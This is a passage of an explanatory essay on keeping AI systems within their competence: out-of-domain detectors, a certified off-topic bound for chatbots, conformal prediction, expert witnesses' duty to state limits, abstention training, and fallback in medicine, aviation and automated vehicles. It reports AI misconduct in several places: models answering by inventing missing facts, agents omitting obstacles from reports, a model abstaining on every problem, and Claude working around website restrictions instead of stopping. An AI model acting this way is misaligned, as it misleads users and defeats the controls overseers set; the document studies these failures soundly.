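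A hospital cannot simply choose the top-scoring detector from such a table, because a detector's performance can depend heavily on the model it is used with. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a detector that compared each image with its nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 81.5% with one model and 44.8%, which is worse than chance, with another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of a model that had the same design but different training, and found that a classifier's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors worked with it. A vendor's update could therefore make the X-ray reader more accurate but its detector worse, so the hospital has to retest both.

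The most direct reply to Li's objection is to train the detector on some out-of-domain inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for software that identifies plant diseases, includes a method that learns from the unlabelled mix of in-domain and out-of-domain images a system receives in use. *ASAT* (2025) has people label the inputs that the detector flags, then adjusts both the score and the threshold while limiting the share of out-of-domain inputs that get through. This approach suits the emergency ward because the hospital can train a detector knowing only which films came from children or portable machines, without waiting to learn who had pneumonia. Its weakness is that the first films of any new kind arrive before the detector has been trained on any examples.

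Developers of text systems often use a large, general text collection in place of the out-of-domain messages they expect. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that it is hard to find examples that fully represent what a system will encounter in use.

A deployer can also use a language model to screen inputs. The help desk in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) assists scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A quick call to a language model classifies each incoming message as on or off topic, letting through questions about structures, policies and data formats and rejecting sales pitches and job applications. If the archive's documents do not cover an on-topic question, the main model is instructed to state this, so the result depends on how well that model can abstain.

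*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a filter for language models that is trained only on in-domain text. The filter records which internal features become active as a message passes through the model's layers, learns which features usually follow which, and flags messages that break the pattern. The paper compares it with a likelihood ratio between a language model and a copy further trained on in-domain text. A message is probably out of domain if the copy assigns it no higher probability than the original does.

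Both methods were much worse at separating messages from the same collection that differed only in topic. On a set of requests covering 150 narrow purposes, such as particular banking queries, the new filter's performance fell sharply with the smaller of the two models tested. Shaheen and Mendelson think its features were too coarse to distinguish such similar purposes. A law firm that has tested a system only on residential leases would have the same difficulty keeping out commercial ones.

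### Why most flags can be false

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if out-of-domain inputs are rare. Suppose one catches 95% of them, wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, and receives 10,000 films, of which 1% are out of domain:

- Of the 100 out-of-domain films, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 familiar films, it flags 495.
- Of the 590 flags in total, 95 are correct, or about 16%.

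In general,

share of flags that are correct = *π* × *c* ÷ [*π* × *c* + (1 − *π*) × *f*],

where *π* is the share of inputs from outside the domain, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. The same detector therefore looks quite different as *π* changes:

| Out-of-domain share | Flags per 10,000 films | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
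| 1% | 590 | 16% |
| 5% | 950 | 50% |
| 30% | 3,200 | 89% |

The detectors that Li and colleagues tested were much weaker than this one. If 1% of 10,000 films are unfamiliar, a detector that catches only 40% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar films raises 535 flags, of which 40 are correct, and misses 60 unfamiliar films.

A flag that is right 16% of the time can still be useful. A flagged film is 16 times as likely to be out of domain as the average film, while the rate among unflagged films drops to about 1 in 1,900. Radiologists would check about six flagged films for each out-of-domain film they found, which is reasonable if a glance is enough. If every flag means a full second reading, the hospital may want a stricter threshold that raises fewer flags but misses more out-of-domain films. Staff who find that five flags in six are false may also stop looking carefully at any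 of them.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from software that detects AI-generated images. With AI-generated images at 1% of the total, only 13% of the alerts from a combination of several detectors were correct, compared with 57% for a single detector, because the combination had 9.4 times the rate of false alarms. A buyer who looked only at the share of fakes caught would miss this. The hospital should therefore estimate its own share of out-of-domain films before setting the threshold, and repeat the estimate from time to time, perhaps with a test on the whole stream of films.

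### A bound on off-topic answers

Another approach is to check a system's output. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for language models with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a health service might want its chatbot to answer only health questions, even when a user deliberately tries to make it answer others.

The method, called VALID, uses two models. The main model, *L*, is capable and general. The guide model, *G*, can be much smaller, and its training text comes only from the permitted domain. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer.

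When a user sends a prompt *x*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The main model proposes an answer *y* that is *N* tokens long.
2. The software calculates *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability of that answer under the main model given the prompt, and *G*(*y*), its probability under the guide model, which never sees the prompt.
3. If log₂[*L*(*y*|*x*) ÷ *G*(*y*)] is at most *kN*, the user gets the answer. The deployer chooses *k*, and a smaller value makes the check stricter.
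4. Otherwise the main model tries again. After *T* failed attempts, the system abstains.

Let *M*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the combined system gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Then, for every possible prompt,

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*).

If an answer fails the check, its probability is zero and the bound holds. If it passes, step 3 implies that *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The main model can generate it at most *T* times, so its total probability is at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no choice of wording can raise it.

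In an example with *T* = 1 and *k* = 2, the main model gives each token of a 10-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide model gives each 0.01. Without the check, the chance of this answer is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. The guide model gives it a probability of 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying that by 2²⁰, or about a million, gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is ten thousand times lower than the chance without the check. The system would never give the answer to this prompt, because the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is about 3.3 per token, above the limit of 2. The bound of 10⁻¹⁴ covers all other prompts.

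But suppose an answer is on the permitted topic and the guide model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.05. The logarithm is then 1 per token, and the answer passes. The bound on its probability is about 10⁻⁷, well above the 10⁻¹⁰ that the main model assigns, so the bound has no effect on it.

The guarantee applies to each answer separately, and there are far too many off-topic answers to add up their bounds. Emde and colleagues therefore report the highest bound for any answer in a finite test set of off-topic answers, which they call *ε*. They suggest that a deployer who handles ten requests a second, and can tolerate one such answer a year, should aim for an *ε* of about 10⁻⁹. Strictly, that limits the risk of any one particular answer, and the combined risk for a set of a thousand answers could be up to a thousand times as high.

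The medical test used an 8-billion-parameter main model and a guide model about a fortieth of its size, trained on some 200,000 questions and answers about biomedical research. The off-topic material was general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography. At the setting that separated the two best, the check rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and only 1% of the medical ones. To tighten the guarantee to an *ε* of 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt, the check had to reject 15% of the medical answers.

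They also measured the effect on a standard test of medical questions. A question counted only if the main model chose the right answer and the check accepted the correct written answer:

| Guarantee (*ε*) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The tightest guarantee in the table loses about a third of the correct answers, which is a lot for a service that people rely on. The looser one may not be enough. At ten requests a second, an *ε* of 10⁻⁵ would allow a particular off-topic answer up to about nine times a day if every user sent the worst possible prompt. The suggested target of 10⁻⁹ lies between the two and probably loses nearly as many correct answers as the tightest. Allowing more attempts recovers some of the lost answers and raises the bound only in proportion to *T*, but each extra attempt takes more computing.

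The guide model also checks an answer without its question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." That is a good answer if the user asked how often a tax return is due, but it would also pass the check if the user had asked how often to shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers would help.

### Prediction sets and their repairs

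A statistical method called conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The hospital first collects calibration films, say 99, for which it knows the right answer. For each, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the X-ray reader gave to the correct label, so a high number means the reader did badly. It takes the 90th smallest of these numbers, say 0.7. For a new film, it forms a set of every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the reader gives pneumonia 80% and no pneumonia 20%, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives 55% and 45%, the set contains both, and the hospital can have a radiologist decide.

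This works because a new film of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The ranking has 100 places with the new film included, so the new film's number is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the reader is inaccurate, since a poor reader just produces larger sets. But the calibration films and the new film must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls exchangeability the "single assumption" behind the guarantee, and distribution shift breaks it.

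Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all films, so it can hide much worse results for children, just as the X-ray reader's overall accuracy can.

Researchers have proposed several repairs, each for a particular kind of shift. If only the mix of inputs changes, the hospital can weight its calibration films as Ulichney and Coston weight test cases. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes this weighting as a way to restore the guarantee. But it needs good estimates of the weights and, like Ulichney and Coston's method, cannot cover kinds of film that nobody has labelled. It also fails if the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as they would if the hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia. Every weight is then 1, so the correction does nothing, as *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* notes about its own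 case.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists other repairs. One handles a change in how common each diagnosis is, if patients with a given diagnosis still produce the same kinds of film. Another protects against every shift up to a chosen size, but usually produces larger prediction sets. Methods for data that arrive over time can adjust the threshold as correct answers come in, though a hospital gets those for only some patients. The hospital has to know roughly what has changed to choose between these repairs.

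Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, compared conformal prediction with a rule designed to limit errors directly. They had small language models choose from fixed lists of options, for example to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types. The conformal system answered only when its set contained a single option. The alternative learned to predict the model's errors from signs such as a narrow gap between the two most likely options, and answered only when the predicted risk was low. They set its threshold on separate labelled cases, so that even a pessimistic estimate of the error rate stayed below 10%. Then they tried both on nine kinds of shifted data, three times each:

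| Model | Rule | Share of questions answered | Errors among answers | Tests with over 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Smaller | Threshold on predicted risk | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Larger | Conformal sets | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Larger | Threshold on predicted risk | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to conformal prediction, which guarantees how often its sets contain the right answer overall, but not how often single-option sets do. But single-option sets are the ones a deployer would be tempted to act on. The alternative did better mostly by answering fewer questions, and it still exceeded the limit in some tests. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for shifts that are missing from the calibration data.

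### On topic and still wrong

All of these checks can work as designed and still let a bad answer through, because an answer can be wrong even when it lies inside the verified domain. Paplhám and colleagues note that the ideal score for detecting out-of-domain inputs does not depend on the system's errors, so it would be the same for an excellent X-ray reader and a useless one. When they ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, some that ranked near the top at detecting unfamiliar inputs ranked near the bottom at finding cases where a better model would have done better.

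Saeed and colleagues similarly found that an input's distance from familiar ones, used alone, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, no better than chance. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some that looked familiar.

Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot how much of a drug to give a baby with a rare metabolic disorder. The question is about medicine, so a filter for off-topic messages lets it through. The reply is in ordinary medical language, so a guide model trained on medical text assigns it a high enough probability to pass. If the reply gives ten times the right dose, it differs from the correct one by a single zero. That is a subtler difference than the one between similar sentences with opposite meanings, which Emde and colleagues acknowledge their guide model may miss.

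A guide model trained only on the kinds of question the deployer has tested, such as those about adults, might miss questions about children, because paediatric medicine shares most of its vocabulary with adult medicine and detectors are weakest on inputs that close to the domain. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask the patient's age before it discusses any dose, and to give no doses for children until someone has tested it on questions about them.

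## The duty to say that a question is outside one's competence

Detectors and filters check an AI system from the outside. Courts and professions also expect experts to judge their own competence and say when a question is beyond it. Developers have begun training AI systems to do the same. This is difficult in both cases because the expert or AI system that must speak up is also the one whose judgment is in doubt, and may have good reasons to keep quiet.

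### The duty as written for people

In English civil cases, experts must help the court on matters within their expertise. Under *Part 35 Experts and Assessors* (2017), this duty overrides any obligation to the party who instructs or pays them. A practice direction published by the Ministry of Justice requires experts to make clear when a question falls outside their expertise, and when they cannot reach a definite opinion, for example because they have too little information. If they can give an opinion only with a qualification, they must state the qualification. If they change their minds after writing a report, they must tell all the parties without delay.

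The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) adds that a test of an expert's independence is whether they would give the same opinion if another party had sent the same instructions.

Much of this wording goes back to *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), an insurance dispute about a ship that had run aground and burned. The trial judge thought that some experts had prolonged the case by misunderstanding their role, so he listed their duties. Experts had to say when a question was outside their field, and they had to describe their opinion as provisional if they lacked enough data.

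The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, gives similar guidance to those who testify. If a court orders a doctor to answer anyway, the Council says the doctor should answer as well as possible and make clear that the matter is outside their competence.

The American Psychological Association's code applies the duty when psychologists lack evidence as well as when they lack training. Psychologists who can't examine the person they are writing about must explain how this affects the reliability of their opinion. The code makes an exception when no qualified psychologist is available, allowing one with closely related training to step in if they make a reasonable effort to learn what the work requires.

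All these duties depend on experts noticing when a question is outside their competence. Expert witnesses in English courts must sign a statement that their report gives their true and complete professional opinion, and they can be held in contempt of court if the statement is false and they did not honestly believe it. This may deter experts from hiding the limits of their competence, but it does nothing when they sincerely fail to see those limits, as people who feel like experts often do.

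### Why experts keep quiet

A party to a lawsuit chooses its own expert and wants answers it can use, so its lawyer has little reason to rehire an expert who referred half the questions to a colleague.

Experimental evidence suggests that experts' opinions are influenced by which side pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The experiment did not test whether experts also hide the limits of their competence, but the same pressure probably has some effect there too.

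English courts can reduce the pressure by having the parties use a single joint expert. They can also have opposing experts testify together, so that each can question the other.

Experts may also fear that admitting a limit will damage their credibility. The case of Clarke (2025), in *Julia Tosh v Vivek Gupta*, suggests that hiding a limit can damage it more. Tosh had surgery for haemorrhoids in 2019 and developed a rare complication with lasting effects. She argued that her surgeon had graded the haemorrhoids as more severe than they were, and had not properly explained the risks or the alternatives. To judge these claims, the court needed to know what a competent surgeon would have done in 2019.

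Tosh's expert, Michael Thompson, was a retired colorectal surgeon with more than 25 years' experience. In cross-examination he said that he had removed haemorrhoids from few patients and had operated on none after 2010. He agreed it was "a reasonable point" that he would find it difficult to identify the standard of a competent haemorrhoid surgeon in 2019. Tosh's own barrister conceded that Thompson's expertise on the issues in dispute was limited. Thompson had also failed to address the surgeon's side of the case in either of his reports.

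The surgeon's expert, Robin Phillips, had run clinical trials on haemorrhoids and made concessions where they were due. The judge preferred his evidence wherever the two experts disagreed. Tosh lost, partly because of Thompson's evidence and partly because the judge found her own memory of the consultations unreliable (Gold, 2025, *Informed consent and the temptations of hindsight*). The Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, concluded from the case that experts who refuse to make reasonable concessions risk their credibility.

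That should encourage experts to be candid, but Thompson's admission came late for Tosh. One of his reports was dated July 2021, but he did not concede until a trial in June 2025 that he could not speak for surgeons in 2019. If he had said so at the start, her lawyers could have looked for an expert who could.

In another case described by the Expert Witness Institute, two experts went beyond the same limit. A dentist was appealing against her removal from the professional register. A disciplinary committee had found that she wrote patient notes after the event and passed them off as written at the time. The investigators' agents had scanned the notes badly and then lost or destroyed the originals.

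The regulator's two experts both gave opinions on whether the notes were contemporaneous, though neither was an expert on the authenticity of documents. One, a specialist in dental fee claims, went through the records saying which were likely to be genuine, and even gave a view on possible scanning errors without knowing how the records had been scanned. The other, a dental surgeon, added the caveat that the regulator should obtain comparable notes from the dentist's practice. The judge considered them equally unqualified on this point but accused only the fee specialist of acting as an advocate. The surgeon's caveat was more useful than a bare admission of ignorance because it specified what evidence to get.

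Experts can be skilled in their field and still breach these duties. In July 2026 the judge in *Various claimants -v- Mercedes Benz Group AG and others* (2026), a High Court case about diesel emissions, criticised three experts for not complying with their duties. The Academy of Experts' *Being an Expert Is Not the Same as Being an Expert Witness* points out that they did not lack technical expertise. The Expert Witness Institute draws one lesson from the case that experts should always defer to the experts in other fields whom the parties have instructed.

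### When guessing pays

AI developers can create the same pressure without intending to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns *c* and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

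while abstaining earns *c* for certain. The best policy is to answer only when *p* is greater than *c*. If abstaining earns nothing, even a one-in-a-million guess is better than admitting ignorance.

For example, a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It knows 60 answers and has no idea about the other 40, so guessing gets it about 10 more:

| Credit for abstaining (*c*) | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
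|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 80 |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outranks an equally knowledgeable one that admits what it doesn't know. This gives developers who want high rankings a reason to build models that guess.

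They propose that each test state a confidence target *t* in its instructions and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with abstaining worth 0. Answering then pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

The right incentive is not enough if the model misjudges *p*. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the model acts as though it had a 90% chance of being right on questions where its true chance is 60%. It will answer them all and average 0.6, when it could have had 0.8 by not answering. Training can correct this on questions like those in the training data, but the model may misjudge its chances again when its inputs change.

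### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes new questions made by deleting the background from maths and science problems. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, even if it answered part of the question.

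The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical set. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate. Often the model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. A system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer) that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

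These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In August 2026, for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions of a different kind to 14 models, including some newer ones. The questions were about invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and values the researchers had blacked out of a document. Overall honesty scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Claude 5 Sonnet gave an unqualified false answer to 16% of the questions, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 63% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Human checks on a sample suggested that the automatic scoring exaggerated the gaps between models.

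The researchers excluded answers that used extended reasoning, so the test can't show whether reasoning still makes models less likely to abstain. It does show that a model can acknowledge one kind of limit and not another. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities but eleventh on blacked-out documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on the documents. So a deployer can't assume that a model that abstains when a document is blacked out will also abstain when asked about a drug that doesn't exist.

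### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A model might answer an impossible question because it doesn't notice that the question is impossible, or because it notices and answers anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the other cases they made up the missing detail or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

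The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it could correctly abstain at one of these interruptions. They also trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier's accuracy was usually above 80%.

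This doesn't prove that the models "knew", to use the title's word. A classifier can detect information that a model contains but does not use. The interruptions are better evidence, because in those cases the model itself gave the right response.

Liu and colleagues monitored the models for this signal and nudged them towards abstaining when it appeared. The weakest model's abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62% to 61%. For the strongest model, abstention rose from 54% to 78% and accuracy fell from 67% to 65%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from models detecting a problem but not acting on it, and better incentives ought to help with that.

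### Rewarding a model for stopping

Giving a model partial credit for abstaining during training can teach it to abstain every time or almost never, rather than only when a question is beyond its competence. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to find its way through a maze, with a safe square nearby as the fallback. When reaching the safe square earned 0.3 or more, the network soon went there every time instead of attempting the maze. At 0.1 it almost never used the safe square. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on maths with an abstention credit of *c* = 0.4 also ended up abstaining on every problem.

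The cause is the way training works. Let *S*, *A* and *E* be the chances that the model succeeds, abstains or errs on a given problem. Ordinary training tries to increase *S* + *c* × *A*. Once the model abstains 999 times in 1,000, it has almost no successes to learn from, and the push towards solving the problem becomes tiny. Their method, GracefulRL, instead increases

(1 − *c*) × log *S* + *c* × log(1 − *E*).

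The slope of log *S* is 1 ÷ *S*, so when success becomes a thousand times rarer, the push towards it becomes a thousand times stronger. The model can then recover from a habit of always abstaining.

The new formula slightly changes the ideal policy. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem when it tries, it scores highest by always trying when *p* is at least *c*, and otherwise by trying in a share (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *p*) of cases. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.1, it should still try 22% of the time and will give a wrong answer 20% of the time. The ideal policy therefore limits the error rate on any one problem to 1 − *c* but still allows attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

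Arora and colleagues trained language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on maths problems, each with an added instruction that set the level of caution. On AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, the larger model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly when abstaining earned nothing. At the most cautious setting, *c* = 0.8, the share of wrong answers fell to 8.9%, while the share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

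This is a large improvement, but a user would still have to check the remaining answers. The original model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8% and abstained on at least 73%. At least a third of the answers it gave were wrong (8.9% of all problems, out of at most 26.7% answered).

The training had some effect outside maths. On AbstentionBench, a model's F1 score falls if it answers unanswerable questions or declines answerable ones. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.472 at a low level of caution and 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size.

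Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where it uncovers squares on a grid and loses if it hits a mine. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as the fallback:

| Credit for the fallback (*c*) | Boards finished | Games lost to a mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

With a moderate reward for caution, the model finished more boards and hit fewer mines. The researchers suspect that safer moves left it in positions that were easier to win from. With no reward for caution, it hit more mines late in the game, when a reckless move was the only way left to score.

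All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers did not test coding agents or other long tasks. It can also be hard to identify a safe fallback. A model can safely leave a Minesweeper square covered, but stopping halfway through a database change may leave the database in a worse state than continuing would have.

### Obstacles left out of a report

An AI agent usually ends a long task by reporting what it did, and its duty to disclose limits applies to that report as well as to the decision whether to answer. If someone asks for a sales summary from four files and one is missing, the agent can reasonably summarise the other three, as long as it says that the fourth is missing.

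An agent may have little incentive to report that a file was missing. If a program scores only whether the agent produced a summary, admitting the gap earns no credit, just as abstaining earns none on most benchmarks. The agent might then omit the obstacle from its report, much as the reasoning models on AbstentionBench expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer. A deployer can test for this by removing a file and checking whether the agent reports it missing.

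A model can report a missing file more easily than a lack of competence, because a missing file usually produces an error message. If a model doesn't report such obvious obstacles, deployers should not count on it to disclose, without being asked, that it is bad at reading children's X-rays.

### What a declaration is worth

The judge had good reason to believe Thompson when he agreed that he could hardly speak for surgeons in 2019, since the admission damaged his own side. The court could infer nothing from his earlier silence. A deployer should likewise act on an AI system's declaration that a question is outside its competence, but should not treat the absence of one as evidence that the system is competent.

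An admission that a question is outside one's competence is worth less when it carries no penalty. A model rewarded too heavily for abstaining may decline questions it could have answered, as the one that abstained on every maths problem did. Developers therefore have to measure how often a model declines questions within its competence, as well as how often it answers questions outside it.

It is easier to test whether a model declines questions outside its competence than to test whether a person does. Before relying on an X-ray reader, a hospital could give it 200 labelled films of children and count how often it declined the ones it would have misread. Nobody could put a surgeon through 200 such trials. But the result would apply only to films like those 200, because declining appropriately at one kind of limit is poor evidence of doing so at another. The hospital would therefore need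 to verify which kinds of films the system reliably declines when it would misread them, separately from which kinds it reads accurately.

A duty to declare limits therefore isn't enough on its own. Courts supplement it with an opposing expert and cross-examination, and even then Thompson's limits came out only at trial. Deployers need limits that don't depend on the model's assessment of its own competence. The hospital should use the date of birth in the patient's record to reject a child's film, whether or not the system flags it, and rely on the system's declarations for problems that the record doesn't show.

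## Handing the case to someone else: referral, supervision and fallback

When an X-ray reader declines a child's film, someone else has to read it soon enough to help the child. Professions whose members often meet cases beyond their competence arrange in advance who will take them. Engineers of automated vehicles plan a *fallback*, the safe action a vehicle takes instead of performing the task, such as stopping or handing over to a person.

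### Arrangements made in advance

The General Medical Council requires British doctors to refer a patient to another suitably qualified practitioner when that serves the patient's needs. It distinguishes referral, in which the doctor transfers responsibility for some of the patient's care, from delegation, in which the doctor assigns a task but stays responsible for the patient's care overall.

A referral fails if the recipient has no room. Under American emergency care law, a hospital that cannot treat an unstable patient may generally transfer them only if the receiving hospital has space and qualified staff and has agreed to take them. Until then, the first hospital has to do what it can.

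Supervision agreements set out in advance how to handle difficult cases. In Texas, the prescribing agreement between a doctor and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant must include plans for consultation, referral and emergencies, and name any doctor who will stand in for the usual one. In most settings, a doctor may supervise no more than the equivalent of seven full-time prescribers, which helps keep the doctor reachable.

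The supervising doctor is often in another building, so the nurse practitioner or physician assistant has to notice when to call the doctor about a patient. The doctor also reviews a sample of patient records, but finds a missed referral this way only after the patient has gone home.

### Pilots who fly on into cloud

A pilot without an instrument rating, the qualification for flying by instruments alone, must be able to see where the aircraft is going. In cloud the horizon disappears, and the pilot can tip into a spiral while feeling level. A pilot who sees cloud ahead can turn back, land elsewhere or radio a controller for help.

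When pilots carry on and crash, the accident is nearly always fatal. AOPA's *Overall Accident Data*, published by an American pilots' association, lists 62 accidents from 2019 to 2023 in which non-commercial aeroplanes flying by sight entered such conditions. Of these, 58 (94%) were fatal, compared with 156 of the 929 accidents (17%) involving non-commercial aeroplanes in 2023.

These are death rates per accident, not per encounter with cloud. The data exclude pilots who entered cloud and came out safely, so the risk of dying from carrying on is lower than 94%, but we can't tell from these data how much lower.

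An instrument rating does not reliably prevent these accidents. AOPA's *Safety Spotlight* examined 111 fatal ones from 2008 to 2020 and found that nearly a third of the pilots had the rating. About 71% of the accidents happened en route, often as the weather gradually worsened and the pilot hoped for better conditions ahead. Few of the accident reports mention an emergency declaration, although AOPA thinks all of these situations justified one.

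Training has not solved the problem either. After a classic study found that pilots kept control for only 178 seconds in such conditions, American student pilots had to take three hours of instrument training, and AOPA created courses on how to turn around and get out. The accidents continued. A pilot who waits until the aircraft is in cloud needs the skill they lack to carry out the fallback, so it is better to decide before take-off at what visibility to turn back.

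AI agents can also continue when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases do not show how often Claude does stop at a restriction.

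Those restrictions limited Claude's permissions rather than its competence, but a deployer who relies on fallback needs the agent to stop when it lacks either one. The experiments with mazes and Minesweeper suggest that training a model to take a fallback can help, but the agent also needs a person it can hand the task to.

### Who takes over from an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle needs a fallback when it is about to leave its operating conditions or when something breaks. The aim is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip (given in Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors*, 2019). Parking on the hard shoulder is a typical example.

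SAE's levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5, specify who has to get the vehicle there. At the lowest two, a person does most or all of the driving. The other four work like this:

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A person, while the system steers and controls speed | The person, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | The system, within its operating conditions | The person, when the system requests it |
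| 4 | The system, within its operating conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself in some places. But SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), explains that the car can't always do this, for example if it fails on a bridge with no shoulder. The driver, who may have been reading, then has to take over just when the driving becomes difficult. At Level 4, a passenger may take over but does not have to. If nobody responds, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, according to *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide from the law firm Simmons Wavelength.

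Software that reads X-rays and passes difficult films to a radiologist is much like a Level 3 car. The arrangement works if the radiologist answers. For nights when no radiologist answers, the hospital needs something closer to Level 4. The software could withhold its diagnosis, mark the film as unread and alert the doctor on the ward.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, on vehicle approval, still had to go through a six-month objection period under a United Nations notice (2026). While drafting the rules, negotiators replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. "Mitigated" is a better word than "minimal" because a stopped car can still endanger other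 people.

### When handing over is worth the delay

A hospital could hand every film to a radiologist, but then it would gain nothing from the software. It should hand a film over when the machine's expected cost of error exceeds the person's plus the cost of delay:

*p*_m × *C* > *p*_h × *C* + *d*,

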